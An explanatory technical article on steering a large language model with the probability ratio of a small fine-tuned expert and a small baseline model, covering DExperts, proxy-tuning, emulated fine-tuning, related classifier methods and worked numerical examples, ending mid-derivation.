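# Steering a large language model with the probability ratio of two small models

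## How three models are combined at each token

Steering by probability ratio changes what a large language model writes without changing the model itself. It uses two copies of a much smaller language model, only one of which has had extra training on targeted content, such as polite dialogue, Python code or favourable film reviews. At each point in a text, the two copies give somewhat different probabilities to every word that could come next. For each word, the method divides the probability from the copy with extra training by the probability from the other copy, then multiplies the large model's probability by the result. This pushes the large model's writing in the direction of the training. The hope is that it then writes roughly as it would have if it had received the training directly.

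The method is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Training a model with tens of billions of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) takes hardware that few research groups have, and the owners of many commercial models keep the weights private. Small models are cheap to train, and many tuned ones are free to download. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights using two models from the same family with 7 billion each. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) steered models as large as a Falcon model with 180 billion weights, also using a pair with 7 billion each.

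Three models run side by side. The *large model* is the one to steer. The *small expert* is a small model trained on the targeted content, and the *small baseline*, which several papers call the "anti-expert", is the same small model without that training. All three are complete language models, unlike the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts network, which are components of a single model.

### Tokens, logits and training

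Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A rare word usually takes several tokens. For example, the translation experiments in *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) split the drug name Abilify into Ab, ili and fy.

Given the text so far (the context), a language model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of the context "So long and thanks for", after which a model might put 0.44 on *all*, 0.33 on *the*, 0.15 on *your* and 0.08 on *that*. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. With *all* in place, the model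 in their example puts 0.77 on *the*. The probability of the two-token continuation *all the* is then 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of a text of any length:

p(y₁, y₂, …, y_N) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ given y₁) × … × p(y_N given everything before it)

Some programs skip the random draw and take the most probable token every time, a practice known as greedy decoding.

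The network does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one number per token, the logit, which can be negative and can be of any size. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities in two steps. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each score by the sum of them all. For a token v with logit s(v):

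p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s(u)) over every token u in the vocabulary

Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by e. If every logit rises by 1, the probabilities don't change, because the numerator and Z grow by the same factor.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data. Jurafsky and Martin describe one common kind, instruction tuning, as further training on questions and commands paired with suitable responses, which teaches a model that predicts general text to answer requests. The small expert is usually a model that has been through both stages, and the small baseline is the same model after pretraining alone.

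### The reweighting rule

Write s_L, s+ and s− for the logits of the large model, the small expert and the small baseline at one position in a text, and p_L, p+ and p− for the corresponding probabilities. The method takes each of the large model's logits and adds the difference between the two small models' logits for the same token, scaled by a number α:

new logit of v = s_L(v) + α × (s+(v) − s−(v))

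Softmax then turns the new logits into a distribution, which we can call q, and the next token comes from q. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, give the rule in this form and also in an equivalent one:

q(v) ∝ p_L(v) × (p+(v) / p−(v))^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand sides do not in general add up to one, so we divide each by their total, the *normaliser*, to get probabilities. The quotient p+(v)/p−(v) is the *expert ratio* of the token v in that context, and the exponent α is the *strength*.

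The equivalence is worth deriving, since much of what people say about the method depends on which form they have in mind. Taking logarithms in the definition of softmax gives s(v) = log p(v) + log Z. Here log Z varies from model to model and from context to context, but within one context it is the same for every token. Substituting this for all three models gives

s_L(v) + α(s+(v) − s−(v)) = log p_L(v) + α log(p+(v)/p−(v)) + C

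where C = log Z_L + α(log Z+ − log Z−). None of the three parts of C depends on v. Exponentiating the whole line turns C into a common factor, exp(C), on every token's score. Softmax divides each score by the sum of the scores, the factor appears above and below the line, and it cancels. What remains is the probability form:

q(v) = p_L(v)(p+(v)/p−(v))^α / Σ_u p_L(u)(p+(u)/p−(u))^α

The normaliser cancels when two tokens a and b are compared. The odds of a against b under q are the large model's odds multiplied by the α-th power of the factor by which the extra training changed those odds in the small model. Greedy decoding uses only the resulting ranking of tokens, so it doesn't require computing the normaliser.

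When the strength α is 0, the large model is unchanged. At 1 the expert ratio applies once, and higher values exaggerate it. A negative value swaps the roles of the two small models, since (p+/p−) to the power −α is (p−/p+) to the power α. DExperts used α = 2.0 to steer away from toxic language, a value chosen after examining the trade-off with fluency. For sentiment, it used the same two small models with α = +3.2 to make text more positive and −3.2 to make it more negative. Later work on fine-tuned chat models mostly leaves α at 1, which requires no adjustment.

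### An example with three tokens

Suppose the context is "The film was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, *boring*, *brilliant* and *long*. The small expert was trained further on favourable reviews. The numbers are invented.

| Token | p_L | p− | p+ | Expert ratio | p_L × ratio | q at α = 1 | q at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *boring* | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.061 |
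| *brilliant* | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 7/3 | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.860 |
| *long* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 0.800 | 1 | 1 |

In the large model, the odds are initially 3.5 to 1 in favour of *boring* over *brilliant*. Training changed the small model's odds from 2 to 1 in favour of *boring* to 3.5 to 1 in favour of *brilliant*, a factor of 7. Dividing the large model's 3.5 by 7 gives odds of 0.5, which matches the combined probabilities of 0.292 for *boring* and 0.583 for *brilliant*. At α = 2 the factor is 49 and *brilliant* gets 86% of the probability. At α = 0.5 the probabilities would be about (0.499, 0.377, 0.124), with *boring* still ahead.

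In the third row, the extra training did not affect *long*, whose expert ratio is exactly 1, yet its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.125 at α = 1 and falls to 0.079 at α = 2. These changes come from normalisation. At α = 1 the reweighted scores add up to only 0.8, so dividing by their sum raises each score by a quarter. At α = 2 they add up to about 1.27, so the division lowers each score. An expert ratio above 1 therefore guarantees only that a token becomes more probable relative to tokens with lower ratios, not that its own probability rises.

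At α = 1, q still differs from p+. The small expert puts 0.70 on *brilliant* and the steered model 0.583, because the large model put more weight on *boring* than the small baseline did, and part of that extra weight carries over to q. If the large model and the small baseline had the same distribution, p_L and p− would cancel, the scores would add up to one without normalisation, and q would equal p+. Mitchell and colleagues start their derivation from this case, using the fact that a fine-tuned model always equals its pretrained version times the ratio of the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one. They note in a footnote that the normaliser is needed only when the pretrained model outside the ratio and the one inside it are of different sizes.

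The method uses the difference of the small models' logits, which is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The example shows why it should not be described as using "the ratio of the logits". Adding a constant to all of a model's logits doesn't change its probabilities, so we can use the natural logarithms of the probabilities as logits. For the three tokens in order, the small expert's logits are then −1.61, −0.36 and −2.30, and the small baseline's are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Dividing the expert's logits by the baseline's gives 3.15, 0.30 and 1.00, which would promote *boring*, the token that the training made less likely. If we add 5 to all six logits, no probability changes, but the quotients become 0.76, 1.22 and 1.00, and their order reverses. Because the quotients depend on an arbitrary constant, they cannot measure the effect of the training. The differences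 are −1.10, 0.85 and 0 in both versions, and exponentiating them gives the probability ratios 1/3, 7/3 and 1. Adding 5 to only one model's logits would shift all three differences by the same amount, and softmax would remove the shift.

### The same sum read the other way round

At α = 1 the new logit is s_L + s+ − s−, and nothing in the arithmetic obliges us to pair the two small models. In the proxy-tuning paper Liu and colleagues point out that the sum can equally be grouped as

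s+ + (s_L − s−)

On this reading, the small expert is the starting point, and the correction in brackets is the difference between a large and a small model that have both had only general training. The correction adds the benefit of scale to a model that already behaves as desired. In the example, the ratio p_L/p− is 1.17 for *boring*, 0.67 for *brilliant* and 1 for *long*. Multiplying p+ by these ratios gives 0.233, 0.467 and 0.100, the same scores as before.

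Mitchell and colleagues illustrate what each model contributes with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small baseline spreads its probability over a year of birth and two cities. The small expert favours the cities over the year but doesn't reliably favour the correct city. The large pretrained model favours the correct city over the wrong one but also gives probability to the year. Under the first grouping, the ratio of the two small models raises the cities relative to the year, and the large model's probabilities favour the correct city. Under the second, the ratio of the large pretrained model to the small baseline raises the correct city relative to the wrong one, which improves on the small expert's probabilities. Both groupings give the same city as output.

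Having both groupings helps when the method fails. Liu and colleagues found that on programming tasks their steered large models usually did no better than the small code expert alone. This is puzzling under the first grouping, since a larger model should have more to offer. In the second, the bracket contains only what larger-scale *generic* pretraining adds, and the researchers hypothesise that this may be of little use to a model already specialised in code.

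The second grouping holds exactly only at α = 1. At other strengths, the sum becomes αs+ + (s_L − αs−), and the term in brackets is no longer a simple difference between a large model and a small one.

### The rule as a product of experts

In the DExperts paper, Liu and colleagues present the rule as a *product of experts*. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, defines this as multiplying several models' distributions together and renormalising. He contrasts it with a mixture, which takes a weighted average of the distributions. Unlike a mixture, a product can be sharper than any of the models in it, because a low probability from any one model pulls the result down. Each model can therefore enforce one constraint while the others enforce the rest. For sentences, he gives the examples of one expert that ensures that tenses agree and another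 that ensures that subject and verb agree in number.

With the numbers above, an equal mixture of p_L and p+ is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), while their renormalised product is about (0.483, 0.483, 0.034). The product cuts the probability of *long* to about a third of the 0.10 that each model gives it. Both models learned from ordinary text that *long* is an unusual choice here, and the product in effect counts this twice.

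Dividing by p− keeps the rule from counting the models' shared preferences twice. The exponents on the three distributions are 1, α and −α, which sum to 1, so when all three models agree, the rule returns the distribution they agree on. A bare product would sharpen it. Hinton notes a similar problem with training experts separately before combining them, where their distributions must be raised to a fractional power to make a sensible starting point for the product.

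Dividing by a model counts as multiplying by an expert, because Hinton allows a factor to be any positive function, not only a probability, and 1/p− is positive. A token can have high probability under the formula without meeting all the conditions that Liu and colleagues state, which are that the large model and the expert both give it high probability and the anti-expert gives it low probability. At α = 2 in the example, *brilliant* ends up at 0.860, although the large model gives it only 0.20 and the baseline gives it 0.30. The two small models affect the result only through their quotient, which can be large even for a token to which both give low probability. Hinton's product, applied to sequences, multiplies the probabilities of whole sequences and normalises once, whereas the steering methods multiply and normalise at every token.

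### What the method needs in order to run

The rule needs a next-token score from each model for every token in the vocabulary. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because the two differ by a constant that cancels. An interface that returns only finished text cannot be used, but one that returns scores for the top few tokens allows a reduced version. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada, a commercial model, OpenAI's interface supplied the top 100 log-probabilities at each step, so they reweighted those 100 tokens and sampled among them. For GPT-3.5 the interface gave only the top five, so in the proxy-tuning paper they used multiple-choice questions, where only the letters A to D matter. Even with more scores, they could not have steered more than one token, because the interface could not continue a partial reply.

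The three models must also share a vocabulary, so that each token in the large model's vocabulary has a corresponding expert ratio from the small models. They need not belong to the same family. Liu and colleagues note that even closed models such as GPT-4 often have a published tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), so it is feasible to build a matching small pair. There are also workarounds for vocabularies that differ.

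Each new token takes one pass through the large model and one through each of the two small ones. Judging by parameter counts alone, a 13-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter helpers should need about 2.1 times as much computation as the 13-billion model by itself, and a 70-billion model with the same helpers about 1.2 times as much. Liu and colleagues measured somewhat larger slowdowns, about 2.4 and 1.5 times, mostly because their program ran the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them in parallel was about as fast as an ordinary tuned model but used three graphics processors.

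Mitchell and colleagues sped up generation in another way. They had the small expert generate a block of several tokens, ran the large model and the small baseline on the whole block in a single pass each, and kept the tokens up to the first one that the full rule rejected. With Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion weights and blocks of eight tokens, this raised the speed on a set of everyday factual questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second without changing the samples. This works because the small expert's predictions are close to the steered model's on most tokens and differ sharply on only a few.

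The two small models should also be given the same context, but in practice they are not always. In the proxy-tuning experiments, the chat-tuned expert received a differently formatted prompt from the other two models because chat models need their input in a particular format. On TruthfulQA, a test built from misleading questions, the expert also received a standing instruction to be helpful, safe and honest, which the other models did not receive. This instruction considerably improves chat models' performance on that test. The quotient p+/p− in that set-up therefore reflects the prompt as well as the training, and some of what it transfers to the large model may come from the instruction.

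### One equation under several names

The equation is older than its best-known applications. In 2019 Dou and colleagues wanted to adapt a translation system trained on, for instance, legal texts to medical ones, without any translated medical texts to train on. They trained one language model on text from the target domain and one on text from the source domain, multiplied the difference between their log-probabilities by a factor β, and added the result to the translation system's log-probabilities. They mention in a footnote that the combined probabilities must be renormalised. The two language models were comparable in size to the translation system but did a different job, predicting English text without seeing the German or Czech original. The method relies on the observation that a change of domain shifts word probabilities in roughly the same way in a language model and in a translation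 model.

DExperts (2021) extended the equation to general text generation and introduced the terms "expert" and "anti-expert." For the toxicity experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the expert on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had. Both models learned the general style of online comments, so dividing their probabilities cancels most of that style and leaves the difference between civil and abusive comments. Liu and colleagues also tried using the large model itself as the expert, which makes the new logit (1 + α)s_L − αs−.

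Emulated fine-tuning, named by Mitchell and colleagues in 2023, uses the pretrained small model as the baseline and the fine-tuned one as the expert, with no α. Their interest was at least as much scientific as practical, since the equation let them combine pretraining at one size with fine-tuning at another and see which abilities depended on the size used for each. They call applying a small pair to a large model *up-scaling* and applying a large pair to a small model *down-scaling*. Down-scaling is of little practical use because anyone able to do it already has the large fine-tuned model. Proxy-tuning followed in 2024, with Alisa Liu as first author, as on the DExperts paper. It applies the same equation to the same kind of model pair, but aims to match directly tuned models on standard benchmarks.

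| Method | Small expert and small baseline | Name for the difference or ratio | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain differential adaptation, shallow version (2019) | Trained on target-domain text; trained on source-domain text | Domain differential | β, adjustable |
| DExperts (2021) | Trained on desirable text; trained on undesirable text | Scaling coefficient (the ratio) | 2.0 for toxicity, ±3.2 for sentiment |
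| Emulated fine-tuning (2023) | Fine-tuned; pretrained only | Behaviour delta, or implicit reward | 1 |
| Proxy-tuning (2024) | Fine-tuned; pretrained only | Logit offset | 1, with 0.2 to 2.0 in one test |

The term "log-importance weight" can refer to two different ratios. It comes from importance sampling, which estimates facts about one distribution from samples of another. Mitchell and colleagues use it for the difference between the large and small *pretrained* models, the bracket in the second grouping, which they apply as weights to the small expert. The common description of the method uses it for the expert ratio p+/p−, applied as weights to the large model. Both usages give the same q at α = 1.

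## What the ratio between the two small models measures

For a single token, the expert ratio compares two predictions in the same context. Multiplying the ratios of successive tokens extends the comparison to a whole text, because each model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities:

p+(text) / p−(text) = r(y₁) × r(y₂) × … × r(y_N)

Here r(y₁) is the expert ratio of the first token, r(y₂) is the expert ratio of the second token given the first, and so on. Statisticians call such a quotient a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of some evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The evidence is the text, and the hypotheses are that the small expert generated it or that the small baseline did.

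Suppose a text has four tokens with expert ratios 7/3, 1, 2 and 0.9. Their product is 4.2, so the text is 4.2 times as probable with the targeted training as without it. The natural logarithms of the ratios add up to the logarithm of 4.2: 0.847 + 0 + 0.693 − 0.105 = 1.435.

### The ratio as evidence about a text

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is of the targeted kind, after reading it, are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If one text in ten in a collection is of that kind, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by a ratio of 4.2 gives odds of about 0.47, or a probability of 0.32.

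This calculation needs a baseline that models the texts *not* of the targeted kind. A model of unfavourable reviews, set against one of favourable reviews, comes close. A pretrained model does not, since it learned from text in general, which already includes some of the targeted kind. With such a baseline, the ratio multiplies the prior probability instead of the prior odds:

P(targeted, given the text) = P(targeted) × p+(text) / p−(text)

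In the example this gives 0.42. It also limits the ratio, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If one text in ten is targeted and both models are exact, no text can have a ratio above 10.

Moore and Lewis (2010) derived this second version in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* to pick useful training text out of a large collection. They wanted sentences resembling the proceedings of the European Parliament, so they scored 133 million newswire sentences with one model trained on the proceedings and another trained on a sample of the newswire. A model trained on the best selection, under 7% of the collection, reached a perplexity of 101 on new proceedings, against 135 for a model trained on everything (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better). Scoring by the proceedings model alone gave a best perplexity of 124, using 36% of the collection.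 Dividing by the baseline corrects for sentences that are probable under the expert merely because they are commonplace.

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, did the same with a pretrained model and a fine-tuned copy of it, the kind of pair used for steering. Each had 150 million weights. They selected the texts in a web corpus that had the highest log ratio and trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on them. When the target was books, this model matched one trained on 25 times as much randomly chosen data (25 billion tokens).

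These results are good evidence that a small pair can rank texts by their closeness to the targeted content, but weaker evidence that the ratio has the right size, which an accurate posterior would require. Moore and Lewis needed only a cutoff that produced a good model, and they said that classification accuracy did not concern them. They also had to divide the log ratio by the number of words. Without that step, the log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, and using it to select text was not significantly better than choosing at random.

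### Steering with a classifier: GeDi and FUDGE

If the ratio can classify texts, a classifier can also do the steering. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, started from Bayes' rule for a single token. Let *a* be an attribute of the finished text, such as formality. Then

p(v, given the context and a) ∝ p_L(v) × P(a, given the context followed by v)

FUDGE multiplies the large model's probabilities by the output of a classifier trained on unfinished texts, each labelled by whether the *finished* text had the attribute. In one test, the system was given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and had to write the second. For a line ending in "fear", it wrote "pretty" after seven syllables, which left room for "clear" as the tenth. It met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of the same language model and none for the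 model by itself.

The connection with the expert ratio appears if we divide the classifier's output by P(a, given the context), which is the same for every token and so drops out in normalisation. By Bayes' rule,

P(a, given the context followed by v) / P(a, given the context) = p(v, given the context and a) / p(v, given the context)

The right-hand side is an expert ratio whose expert is the baseline restricted to texts with the attribute. For an ideal pair, a ratio of 2 means that adding the token doubles the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. Like the classifier's output, this ratio reflects how the text is likely to continue, because texts that end in the right rhyme also contain the words that lead up to it.

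Classifiers and pairs of small models learn from different data. For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained their classifiers on 10 million texts generated by the model they were steering, so the classifiers estimated how that model's own sentences tend to turn out. The ratio between two small models reflects the texts they were trained on, and applying it to a large model assumes that the same shift suits the large model too. A classifier also has to examine each candidate token separately, so Yang and Klein considered only the large model's 200 most probable tokens at each step, whereas each small language model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass.

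Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, got this speed by building the classifier out of language models. They trained one small model on labelled texts, each preceded by a code for its class, and ran it twice at every step, once with the code for the desired class and once with the code for the opposite. The two runs play the parts of expert and baseline. GeDi does not multiply their quotient into the large model's probabilities, however. It first converts the quotient into the probability that the text belongs to the desired class. If O stands for the odds of that class given the text so far, the weight on token v is

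O × r(v) / (1 + O × r(v))

This conversion makes the strength of the steering depend on O. In the film example, with ratios of 7/3 for *brilliant* and 1/3 for *boring*, the expert ratio favours *brilliant* by a factor of 7 whatever the value of O. Under GeDi's formula the factor is 6.9 when O is 0.01, 2.8 when O is 1 and only 1.03 when O is 100. Once the text so far is clearly classified as favourable, GeDi's formula has almost no effect, whereas multiplying by the expert ratio steers as strongly as before. In practice, Krause and colleagues modified the formula by raising the weight to a power above 1, dividing the log probabilities by the length of the text so far and removing tokens with a low class probability.

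In the DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues found that multiplying directly by the ratio steered more effectively than GeDi did. They compared against models that GeDi's developers had released, so the difference may come partly from how the models were trained.

### Training the expert on the content alone

The expert's training also affects what the expert ratio measures. This is easiest to see with ideal models, which have enough data and capacity to match the distribution of their training text exactly. Let t(v) be the probability that v comes next in the targeted content, given the context.

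If the expert's extra training uses only the targeted content, p+ approaches t, and the expert ratio approaches t(v)/p−(v). A token that never follows this context in the targeted content has t(v) = 0, so its ratio falls towards zero. Multiplying the large model's probability for that token by the ratio then gives a product that also falls towards zero, however high the original probability was.

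Real fine-tuning stops short of this limit but moves towards it. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on various kinds of text and tracked how well they still predicted their pretraining data. The predictions got steadily worse during fine-tuning, and the damage was greater for larger fine-tuning sets and for smaller models. The effect of model size is a drawback for a method that relies on small models. In the formula they fitted for scientific papers, the main forgetting term is inversely proportional to model size to the power 0.74, so it is about 13 times as large for their smallest model as for their largest. They did not test models as large as the 7-billion-weight pairs common in steering.

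### Mixing the content into the corpus from the start

The expert can instead learn from a corpus that contains both general text and the targeted content. Let π be the share of targeted texts in this corpus, and suppose the remainder comes from the same source as the baseline's corpus. Write T(x) for the probability of the text so far, x, within the targeted content, and P−(x) for its probability in general text. The ideal expert gives x a probability of

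πT(x) + (1 − π)P−(x)

and gives x followed by v a probability of

πT(x)t(v) + (1 − π)P−(x)p−(v)

Dividing the second expression by the first yields the expert's next-token prediction:

p+(v) = w × t(v) + (1 − w) × p−(v), where w = πT(x) / (πT(x) + (1 − π)P−(x))

By Bayes' rule, w is the probability, given the text so far, that it belongs to the targeted content. The expert therefore has a classifier inside it, in effect, and blends the two predictions accordingly. Dividing by p−(v) gives the expert ratio:

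r(v) = (1 − w) + w × t(v)/p−(v)

Since t(v) cannot be negative, the ratio never falls below 1 − w. Take a token with t = 0.5 and p− = 0.001, such as a name that the targeted content uses constantly and other text rarely:

| How the expert was made | Ratio when t = 0.5 and p− = 0.001 | Ratio when t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Content mixed in, w = 0.01 | about 6 | 0.99 |
| Content mixed in, w = 0.9 | about 450 | 0.1 |
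| Content alone | 500 | 0 |

If the large model assigned the same probabilities as the baseline in this context, steering at α = 1 would raise the name's probability from 0.1% to 0.6% in the first case, 45% in the second and 50% in the third.

The value of w changes as the text continues. Suppose 1% of the corpus is targeted content, so w starts at 0.01. If each of the next ten tokens is twice as probable in the targeted content as elsewhere, the odds rise by a factor of 1,024, from 1/99 to about 10, and w reaches 0.91. An expert made this way has little effect on a neutral prompt and a strong effect once the text resembles the targeted content. An expert fine-tuned on the targeted content alone steers the large model from the first token, because its extra training includes no other text.

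The mixed expert assigns a whole text at least (1 − π) times the probability the baseline does, because general text makes up a share 1 − π of the expert's corpus. If π is 1%, the ratio for any whole text is at least 0.99. For an expert trained only on the content, the ratio for a whole text is zero if the expert assigns zero probability to even one token.

These figures are calculated for ideal models. A real network has limited data and capacity, so its predictions may not follow w closely.

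A compromise is to fine-tune on the targeted content with a little pretraining data mixed in. Bethune and colleagues found that making pretraining data 1% of the mixture prevented most forgetting, with almost no effect on how well the models learned the target. The ideal-model arithmetic may explain why so little is enough. With general text at 1% of the mixture, the expert's probability for a general text is at least a hundredth of the baseline's. The total loss in log probability is then at most 4.6, or less than 0.005 per token over the 1,024-token sequences that Bethune and colleagues used. They offer a different but compatible explanation, that the pretraining data anchors useful features in the network.

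### What else the ratio picks up

The content's distribution t covers every feature of the targeted texts, including their layout, usual length and any habits of their writers. The expert learns all of these features, and the ratio reflects them.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares a 32-billion-weight model's next-token distributions before and after different kinds of training, as the model answered competition mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, left the distributions nearly unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one method and more than 98% with another. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed them at far more positions. The changes from reinforcement learning were largest at the start of an answer and rose again slightly at the end, which the team connects with formatting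 and with ending the answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) also reports broader shifts after supervised tuning than after reinforcement learning, many of them in words tied to formatting and description. A small expert trained by imitation will therefore have ratios different from 1 at many tokens that have little to do with the intended skill or attribute.

The ratio reflects the length of the targeted texts through the probability of the end-of-text token. If those texts are short, the expert makes this token more probable early on, and the steered model tends to stop sooner.

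The subject of the training data can also leak into unrelated contexts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. The researchers compared each tuned model's internal activity with the original model's on the first few tokens of random web text, and averaged the differences. When they amplified this average difference and added it to the tuned model's activity, the model wrote about the training subject in reply to unrelated requests. Mixing other data into the fine-tuning mostly removed the effect, although in some cases the models then learned the intended material less well. The experiments examined internal activity rather than output probabilities, so they do not show how large the leak would be in an expert ratio, but they make it risky to assume that the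 ratio stays at 1 whenever the context is unrelated to the training.

Forgetting lowers ratios for reasons unrelated to the content. If fine-tuning has made the expert worse at recalling a city's name, that name gets a ratio below 1, and steering lowers the name's probability in the large model, even though the large model could recall it. The ratio can also reflect unequal amounts of training, because an expert trained more than its baseline may be better at predicting ordinary English.

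### Choosing a matched baseline

Dividing the expert's probability by the baseline's cancels whatever the two models have in common. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Axelrod, 2017) points to the extreme case, in which the two models' corpora come from the same distribution and every text gets a log ratio of zero. In practice, two models trained separately on such corpora would still differ somewhat by chance. Training such a pair, with no targeted content in either corpus, would show how much of a measured ratio is noise.

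For the ratio to isolate one attribute, the baseline should have the same architecture, size, vocabulary and starting weights as the expert. It should also receive the same amount of training, on texts that match the expert's in subject matter, format and typical length and differ only in the attribute. Moore and Lewis took some of these precautions. They cut their newswire sample to 48.5 million tokens to match the 48.2 million in the parliamentary proceedings, and gave both models the same vocabulary.

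A model trained on favourable film reviews might give the word *cinematic* a probability of 0.02 in some context, while a model trained on unfavourable reviews also gives it 0.02 and a pretrained model gives it 0.0001. Dividing the favourable model's probability by the unfavourable model's gives a ratio of 1, which leaves the word's odds unchanged relative to other neutral words. Dividing it by the pretrained model's gives 200, which pushes the large model towards writing about films. Krause and colleagues, who use the same word to illustrate the point, tested it by asking models to continue the openings of book chapters in a positive or negative tone. Annotators thought that 55% to 65% of the continuations resembled film reviews when the small review-trained model wrote them itself, compared with 2% to 16% when the contrast between its two classes steered a larger model.

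A poorly matched pair made the text worse when Liu and colleagues replaced the non-toxic expert in DExperts with the large model. Perplexity rose from 32 to 52, and the outputs became more repetitive. The anti-expert was trained on online comments and the large model on web pages, so their ratio reflected the difference between comments and web pages as well as toxicity. Even the original pair was not fully matched, since the non-toxic expert was trained on almost nine times as many comments as the anti-expert.

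A baseline with only pretraining fails most of these conditions, but that can be deliberate. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning aim to reproduce the whole effect of fine-tuning, including the format and manner of reply, which the user also wants. For that purpose, the baseline should be the exact model the expert was fine-tuned from. That baseline is the wrong choice for someone who wants to change a text's tone without changing its subject.

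### Inverting the ratio

A strength of −1 multiplies the large model's probabilities by p−(v)/p+(v), the *inverted ratio*. This steers the large model away from the targeted content. Researchers use it for unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain material. In the ideal case, the large model's distribution equals p+, the distribution of an expert whose corpus included the content. The product is then p+ × (p−/p+) = p−, and the content's influence disappears.

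How the expert was trained matters even more when the ratio is inverted. If the content was mixed into the training data from the start, the expert ratio is at least 1 − w, so the inverted ratio is at most 1/(1 − w), which is 1.01 when w is 0.01 and 10 when w is 0.9. The name in the earlier example, with an expert ratio of about 6, drops to about a sixth of its former weight, while unrelated tokens barely change. If the expert was trained on the content alone, the inverted ratio has no such ceiling. If the baseline gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the expert gives it 0.0000001, inversion multiplies the token's weight by 1,000, even though the expert's probability may be low only because of forgetting during training.

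Steering away from one thing also differs from steering towards its opposite. Liu and colleagues tried to make text more positive with only an anti-expert, a model of negative reviews, and again used the large model as the expert. On prompts that the large model always continued negatively, 4% of the continuations became positive, compared with 36% when they added a positive expert. The full pair ran at a higher strength, 3.2 against 2.0, which may account for some of the gap. But a model of negative reviews only provides information about what to avoid, and many of the tokens it makes improbable are neutral or irrelevant rather than positive.

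## When a small model's change can stand in for a large model's

The steered model matches the directly tuned large model only if the training would have changed the large model in the same way as it changed the small one. Write p_D for the next-token distribution of the directly tuned large model. At α = 1, the rule reproduces p_D in a given context if and only if

log(p_D(v) / p_L(v)) = log(p+(v) / p−(v)) + c, for every token v

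where c may depend on the context but not on the token. We can call this the *transfer condition*. The derivation takes one line in each direction:

- If q = p_D, then p_D(v) = p_L(v)(p+(v)/p−(v)) / Z, and taking logarithms gives the condition with c = −log Z.
- If the condition holds, then p_D(v) = exp(c) × p_L(v)(p+(v)/p−(v)). Both p_D and q add up to one, so exp(c) must equal 1/Z, and p_D = q.

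The constant drops out when we compare two tokens. The condition therefore requires training to multiply the odds of any token against any other by the same factor in both models. In the film example, training multiplied the small model's odds of *brilliant* against *boring* by 7. Suppose direct training would have given the large model probabilities of 0.20 for *boring*, 0.70 for *brilliant* and 0.10 for *long*. This would have multiplied the large model's odds of *brilliant* against *boring* by 12.25, so the condition fails. The steered model gives *brilliant* a probability of 0.583 instead of 0.70.

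If the condition holds only approximately, and the difference between its two sides varies by at most δ from token to token, every steered probability is within a factor of exp(δ) of the correct one. In the example, δ is 0.56, so the probabilities could be off by a factor of up to 1.75. The largest actual error is a factor of 1.46.

Rearranging the condition gives log(p_D/p+) = log(p_L/p−) + c, so the difference in log-probability between the large and small models must be the same after training as before, up to the constant c. The condition therefore fails when the large model learns more than the small one from the same data.

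### The argument from reward maximisation

Mitchell and colleagues justify emulated fine-tuning with an argument from reinforcement learning. Mitchell and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a search for a model whose responses earn a high reward but which stays close to the pretrained model. They measure closeness by the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) of a distribution m from a distribution p:

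KL(m‖p) = the sum over x of m(x) × log(m(x)/p(x))

This is the average, over samples from m, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the sample is under m than under p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With a reward function R and a penalty weight λ, the aim is to find the m that maximises

(average of R under m) − λ × KL(m‖p)

A short proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) identifies the maximum. Writing both terms as one sum turns the objective into

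λ log Z − λ × KL(m‖m_R), where m_R(x) = p(x) exp(R(x)/λ) / Z

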